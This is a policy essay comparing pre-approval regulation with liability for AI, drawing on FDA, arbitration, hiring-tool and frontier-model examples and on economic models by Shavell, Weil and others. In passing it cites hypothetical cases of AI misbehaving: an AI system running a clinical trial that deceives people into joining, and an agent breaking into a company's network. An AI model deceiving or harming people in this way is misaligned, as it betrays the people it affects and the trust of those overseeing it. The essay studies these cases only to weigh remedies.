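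Delegation can work. The FAA has relied on it for decades, during which flying became very safe, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf and barred managers from interfering with them. AI regulators will face the same shortage of specialists. The European Commission's small AI Office, for example, will depend heavily on tests that developers run.

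### Delay

Approval delays good products along with bad ones, and the people who would have benefited rarely know what they missed. The approval system itself may also not be ready, as Europe's postponement shows. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the new dates was to give companies the necessary technical standards before they had to comply. Meanwhile, makers of high-risk systems have been free to sell them without the checks.

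Defenders reply that a regulator can commit to deadlines. The ICC Court reads drafts in its fast-track cases within two to three weeks, and since 2016 it has cut its own fees if it causes an unjustified delay (ICC 2016). But a deadline can produce hasty approvals. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the analysis. A regulator with deadlines should at least compare its last-minute approvals with the rest.

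### Capture

Regulators can come to serve the firms they supervise, and the risk is greater when applicants choose and pay their own certifiers. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and the EU has since required certifiers to make unannounced visits.

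The best evidence that better rules can help comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most, but an AI regulator could copy all of them. In Europe, by contrast, notified bodies still compete for the manufacturers' business.

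### Barriers to entry

Large companies can absorb the cost of an application more easily than small ones. If approval costs $2 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $2 billion in sales and 40% for one with $5 million. The small company may never apply, and the large one then faces less competition. This gives established developers a reason to support licensing even if it does nothing for safety.

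Regulators can charge small firms less, as the FDA does, but the fee is usually a small part of the total cost, and testing costs the same whatever the size of the firm. A better approach is to require approval only where the danger is greatest. Anderljung and colleagues would limit their rules to frontier models, whose developers already spend enormous sums on computing, so the cost of an evaluation should not keep anyone out. That holds only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive to develop. If a small company could train an equally dangerous model cheaply, the regulator would have to either exempt the model or extend the burden to small firms.

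### Change after approval

An award doesn't change after the ICC has approved it, but a developer may update a chatbot every few weeks. If approval takes three months and the developer produces a new version each month, the developer will have replaced the model before the regulator finishes evaluating it. Even a single change can make an approval meaningless, as happened with MCAS.

Defenders of pre-approval point to the plans the FDA accepts for medical devices, in which the maker describes future changes in advance. The AI Act normally requires a new assessment after a substantial change, but it makes a similar exception for systems that keep learning if the maker described the change in the original assessment. Such plans work best for narrow products, where the maker can say in advance what will change and what a good result looks like. Nobody could write one with much confidence for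 a frontier model, because its developers often do not know what a new version will be able to do until they have trained it.

The regulator could instead approve the developer's testing procedure and let the developer release any version that passes. This is closer to licensing the firm than to approving the product. It carries the risk Power described, that auditors examine the controls and never look at the work. A regulator that does this should also test some versions itself, without warning and with questions the developer has not seen.

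## Choosing between review afterwards and approval beforehand

An American drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine, and patients can still sue if the medicine harms them. Many dangerous activities are controlled in both ways, so whoever designs the rules usually must decide how much to rely on each. Economists have mostly studied this choice by comparing safety regulation, which sets requirements beforehand, with liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Liability is a form of backstop review in which the court orders compensation instead of cancelling an award.

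### Shavell's four factors, and irreversibility

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, final version 1984) compares the two on four factors, one of which is who knows more about the risk. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in the backyard. No agency could know the chance that the tree will hit the neighbor's garage, so it makes sense to let the owner decide how careful to be and pay for any damage. But an agency can easily learn how to pasteurize milk safely and require every dairy to do it.

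Liability is also weaker when the injurer may be unable to pay for the harm, as when a dam collapses, or may never be sued. A patient with lung cancer may not know whether a workplace, an X-ray or bad luck caused it. If a harm is spread thinly over many people, a lawsuit may not be worthwhile for any of them.

The remaining factor is administrative cost. Courts spend money only when harm occurs, while inspectors must visit safe firms too. But Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the legal process costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

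Irreversible harm needs to be considered separately, because these factors measure harm in money. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, find that liability for negligence is inefficient on its own when compensation can only be partial, as after a death. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a related worry that firms may treat a price on harm as permission to carry on. This matters most when money cannot undo the damage. Regulators also have less opportunity to learn from mistakes when harm is irreversible.

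### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets plans a release that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million. The developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $100 million. A precaution that costs $200 million and removes the risk would leave society $300 million better off, but the developer would lose $100 million by taking it.

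Raising the damages would not help, because the developer already loses everything at $10 billion. The developer also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller unless the harm would fall below that amount. It would gain nothing from a precaution that reduced the harm from $50 billion to $15 billion, even though that precaution would be worth $350 million to the public. If victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the harm and suing, the developer's expected liability would fall to $50 million.

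A law could require the developer to have more at stake. With $20 billion at risk, it would just break even on the precaution. If it had to insure the full $50 billion, a fair premium would be $500 million without the precaution and close to zero with it, so taking the precaution would save the developer about $300 million. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Shavell points out that insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are.

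### What it costs to check everything

Pre-approval avoids the problem of limited assets, but somebody has to pay for the checks. Suppose an institution screens 10,000 draft awards at $500 each, and 1% of them contain a serious AI error. The screening costs $5 million in total, which is $50,000 per error found if the screeners catch all 100, or $100,000 if they catch half.

Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs the parties. If each error costs $200,000, screening that catches half of them pays for itself when more than 0.5% of drafts contain one. If AI tools improve and only 0.1% of drafts contain an error, the institution would spend $1 million for each one it caught. It could save money by screening only the awards whose arbitrators admit to using AI, but that would give arbitrators a reason not to admit it.

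Later review costs less in total than approval beforehand but may cost more for each error it corrects. If losing parties bring 20 challenges over AI errors, at a combined cost to both sides of $200,000 per challenge, and courts correct five errors, the parties spend $4 million, or $800,000 per correction. The rest of the benefit must come from arbitrators taking more care because they fear a challenge.

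### Why the two can work better together

Shavell models firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set one standard for everyone. If the regulator relies on the standard alone, it should require each firm to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safest firms and too little for the most dangerous. The table gives his results when firms are also liable.

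| Assets of each firm | Chance that a victim sues | Better of the two alone | Best standard when firms are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, using both is better than using either alone. Because the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous firms to exceed the standard, the regulator can set it lower, which saves the safest firms some money. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires.

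Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion even for firms that can pay and expect to be sued, because these firms are unsure how much care a court will demand. Calfee and Craswell had found that such uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. The working-paper version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), shows that firms take too little care when uncertainty is great, as with the law on a new technology such as genetic engineering. A minimum standard helps in that case, but when uncertainty is slight, firms already take too much care and a minimum makes this worse.

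The regulator should set the minimum below the level of care it wants. To see why, suppose an arbitrator thinks a court is equally likely to expect no check of an AI draft, a citation check, a reading of every source, or a fresh analysis. The penalty for falling short is $3,600, and reading every source is the sensible amount of care. Her institution then makes the citation check compulsory, which rules out the possibility that the court will expect no check.

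| What she does | Cost | Expected total without a minimum | Expected total with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $2,700 | Not allowed |
| Looks up the citations | $500 | $2,300 | $2,900 |
| Reads every source | $1,500 | $2,400 | $2,700 |
| Redoes the analysis | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Without the minimum, she only looks up the citations. The rule requires no more than that, but it leads her to read every source because it makes her think a court will expect more. This assumes that people interpret a minimum that way. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) note that the general argument needs one more mild assumption.

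The result reverses if courts treat the minimum as sufficient. The arbitrator would then spend $500 on the citations and face no further risk, so she would have no reason to read the sources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers, in which those who join a private oversight scheme would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm from users' misuse of their models. This would encourage developers to join but weaken their incentive to exceed the scheme's requirements. One variant would limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, leaving developers liable for the worst cases.

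### Four uses of AI

| | AI-assisted awards | Hiring tools | Medical devices | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk | The arbitrator | The employer and the software maker | The manufacturer, but a regulator can demand trials | The developer, by a wide margin |
| Can the injurer pay? | Usually immune from claims | Usually | Usually | Not for a catastrophe |
| Will someone complain or sue? | Often over false citations, rarely over bad reasoning | Rarely | Sometimes, but a missed diagnosis is hard to trace | Probably, after a visible incident |
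| Cost of checking beforehand | High for each serious error found | Moderate | Low for each patient | Affordable, but the tests are unreliable |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Mostly, with a new hearing | Partly | Often not | Not once a dangerous model has spread |

The factors favor reviewing awards afterwards, with a cheap check added. A new hearing can repair most of the harm, and screening every draft in full would be hard to justify if serious errors are rare. But an institution's staff could look up the citations for far less than $500 an award. To catch bad reasoning as well, the institution would need to read a sample of awards itself.

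New York's experience suggests that complaints are a poor way to police hiring tools. Approving the software once would solve only part of the problem, because the same tool may have an impact ratio of 0.9 among one employer's applicants and 0.7 among another's. Regular audits and random inspections suit hiring tools better. Most employers can afford to pay a fine, so inspections backed by large enough fines could influence them.

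The case for pre-approval is strongest for medical devices. If a program misses a patient's cancer, the patient may die without anyone connecting the death to the software. One set of tests also covers every hospital that buys the device, so an approval that costs $2 million adds only $2 a scan if the device reads a million scans. The regulator still needs reports from hospitals afterwards, because the device may perform worse on their equipment than it did in the tests.

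With frontier models, these factors conflict. Developers know far more than regulators, which favors liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, and nobody could recall a stolen model, so it makes sense to treat ordinary and catastrophic harms differently. Liability can work when an agent breaks into one company's network, because the victim can sue and the developer can pay. For harm on the scale of the $50 billion example, a regulator has to act before release, or during development if the danger can arise in testing.

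### The case for liability as the main tool

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with giving regulation the leading role, replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil sees the basic problem as developers imposing risks on other people without bearing the cost, and argues that liability corrects this directly. He favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

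Strict liability would also reward developers for inventing safer methods. Under a negligence rule, a developer that follows established practice owes nothing, and there is no established practice yet for making very capable systems safe. A regulator can require known precautions but can't easily order a company to discover new ones. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that even sophisticated advance checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system.

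Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, so he would make developers pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

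The example works best if a near miss is certain. If only one such system in ten caused a near miss that reached court, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for imposing $2 billion of expected harm. The court could multiply the award by ten, but the developer might be unable to pay $20 billion, which is the problem the award was meant to solve. Weil says the method works poorly if warning incidents are unlikely. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that companies might learn to eliminate small incidents without much reducing the catastrophic risk. He would base the award partly on how closely the small incidents and the catastrophic risk are related.

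American law would have to change as well. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. Here the ratio is 200 to 1. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator deciding whether to approve a model has to make the same estimate earlier, with less information. That is a good reply for dangers that give survivable warnings first, but if the first failure may be the catastrophe, a regulator cannot wait for better information.

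His other remedy is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an insurer or enough capital of its own could not deploy the model, so Weil admits that this is partly regulation beforehand. Its success would depend on the insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that liability operates in practice through insurance, and that developers should be made more liable for a type of harm if insurers prove good at reducing it. But insurers may be unwilling to provide cover, and Allen (2026) describes them as pulling back from AI in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If no company offered the required cover, only developers rich enough to insure themselves could deploy these models.

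Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects conflicts over who pays. In Congress, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

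The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, deals more directly with the ability to pay. A business that uses an AI system could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer had gone bankrupt, the victim could still sue the business. A foreign developer would also have to name a US agent to receive legal papers before deploying a system in the country, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, so the liability bill includes a small licensing requirement.

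A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, and they could recover the full amount from any developer in the chain. A developer that released its weights would remain liable for five years if later versions caused a foreseeable catastrophe. Making several developers liable increases the money available to victims, but the damages from a large enough catastrophe could still exceed the developers' combined assets.

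### The case for approval, and what recent models add

Supporters of approval point to harms that liability handles badly. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) lists among their arguments that some harms stay hidden for a long time and that an AI system may be harder to control once built than beforehand. *Certified Safe* (2024) finds approval especially promising for frontier models. It also describes how a company could cheat by falsifying its test results, using the model internally without permission, or deploying a different model from the one the regulator approved. Approval therefore still needs inspections and penalties afterwards.

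A Senate draft bill in September 2026 combined the two approaches. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. Liability that begins only after an existential catastrophe is useless in this model, because nobody would be alive to collect. The paper proposes that developers put up money in advance and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification, even if nothing goes wrong. A developer then rushes ahead only if the prize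 is worth at least

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] / [π × (1 − 2S)]

where I is the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, D the deposit, and S the share of the prize left for the slower developer. Suppose I is $10 billion, π is 90% and S is 30%. Without a deposit, a prize of about $28 billion is enough to start the rush. With a $50 billion deposit, it takes about $42 billion.

The formula does not include the harm from the catastrophe, because a developer that holds back would suffer it anyway if its rival deployed, so fear of it does not slow the race. The deposit slows the race because only the developer that deploys can lose it. But the scheme needs a certifier who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and nobody can yet do this reliably for frontier models. A developer with $10 billion in assets also could not post a $50 billion deposit without outside backing.

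For less extreme harms, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to a model and the firms that build products on it. Those firms pay for safety failures, so they will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally increases investment in safety. Audits and fines raise that investment further without public money, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety and profits but require public money. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, so its results apply better to hiring software than to the race between frontier developers.

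### Making later review stronger

Institutions and regulators can improve later review without requiring approval for every use. A good start is to have the drafting tool save prompts, drafts and edits automatically, so that a court could detect delegation even when the citations are real. The institution could store the record and release it only at a court's request, to protect the secrecy of deliberations. There is little evidence that records improve conduct. Arbitrators might switch to a private chatbot or another method that leaves less to examine, much as the Chilean officials avoided auctions. A court could discourage this by presuming that an arbitrator who used AI and kept no record did not check the draft, unless she proves otherwise. Record-keeping becomes a formality if reviewers only confirm that the log exists or count the edits in it.

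Disclosure lets the parties object or correct a mistake while this is still easy, as they can when the American Arbitration Association's system summarizes their arguments. But few New York employers published the notices that the hiring law may have required, and a long approval procedure gives arbitrators a reason to stay silent. The parties also learn nothing if every award says that the arbitrator "may have used digital tools". The rule should therefore require one specific statement, such as "AI drafted the analysis of damages", and impose no delay.

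Random sampling has the best experimental support, from audits of Indonesian roads and Gujarati factories, but those experiments involved much more checking than most institutions could afford. Suppose experts read 2% of awards and find 70% of the reasoning errors in them, and the institution stops appointing arbitrators whose awards fail. With the figures from the earlier example, checking the reasoning would then be worth $126 to an arbitrator, compared with $18 when only a court might review the award. The experts would have to read about 24% of awards to make a $1,500 check worthwhile for the arbitrator.

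At $5,000 a reading, reviewing 2% of 10,000 awards would cost $1 million, and reviewing 24% would cost $12 million. The smaller sample is still a good way to measure error rates, even if it deters few arbitrators. It loses that value if the readers start scoring the paperwork, as the Indonesian auditors often did.

Penalties work better when they fall on the person who could have checked. In Indonesia, audits reduced theft most where the village head faced an election soon, although sanctions on American lawyers have had no clear effect. A small penalty can be enough if detection is likely. Suppose an arbitrator's award has 20 citations, and checking them reduces the chance that at least one is false from about 18% to 2%. If the institution's staff catch nine in ten of the awards with false citations and cut the arbitrator's fee by $5,000 each time, checking reduces her expected penalty by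 about $730. At three minutes a citation, the check takes an hour, which costs $500 if her time is worth $500 an hour.

Green warned that the person who signs may be blamed for errors that nobody in that position could have caught. In such cases the institution should penalize whoever chose the tool or set the workload.

A stated materiality test would reduce the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues studied. An institution could publish examples of faults serious enough to affect an award, and courts could do the same in their judgments. The test for penalising the arbitrator could differ from the test for annulling the award. For example, an arbitrator could lose part of her fee over any false citation, while a court would annul the award only if the citation was central. This would keep most of the incentive that India's strict rule creates and avoid the cost of rehearing cases over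 minor citations. No court or institution appears to have tried this combination. Arbitrators might respond by adding a standard sentence saying that no single authority was essential to the result, so a court would have to judge a citation's importance from the award's reasoning.

In a seeded-error trial, an institution plants mistakes in AI drafts to measure how well people review them. The experiment with doctors in Pakistan supports using trials this way, but it did not test whether repeating them makes reviewers more careful. An institution could test that by telling half its arbitrators what share of the planted errors they caught, then comparing both groups on new drafts a year later. The trials would become a formality if the institution planted easy errors to report a high score, or reused errors until everyone recognized the pattern. An outside group should therefore choose the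 errors and publish the share caught for each type.
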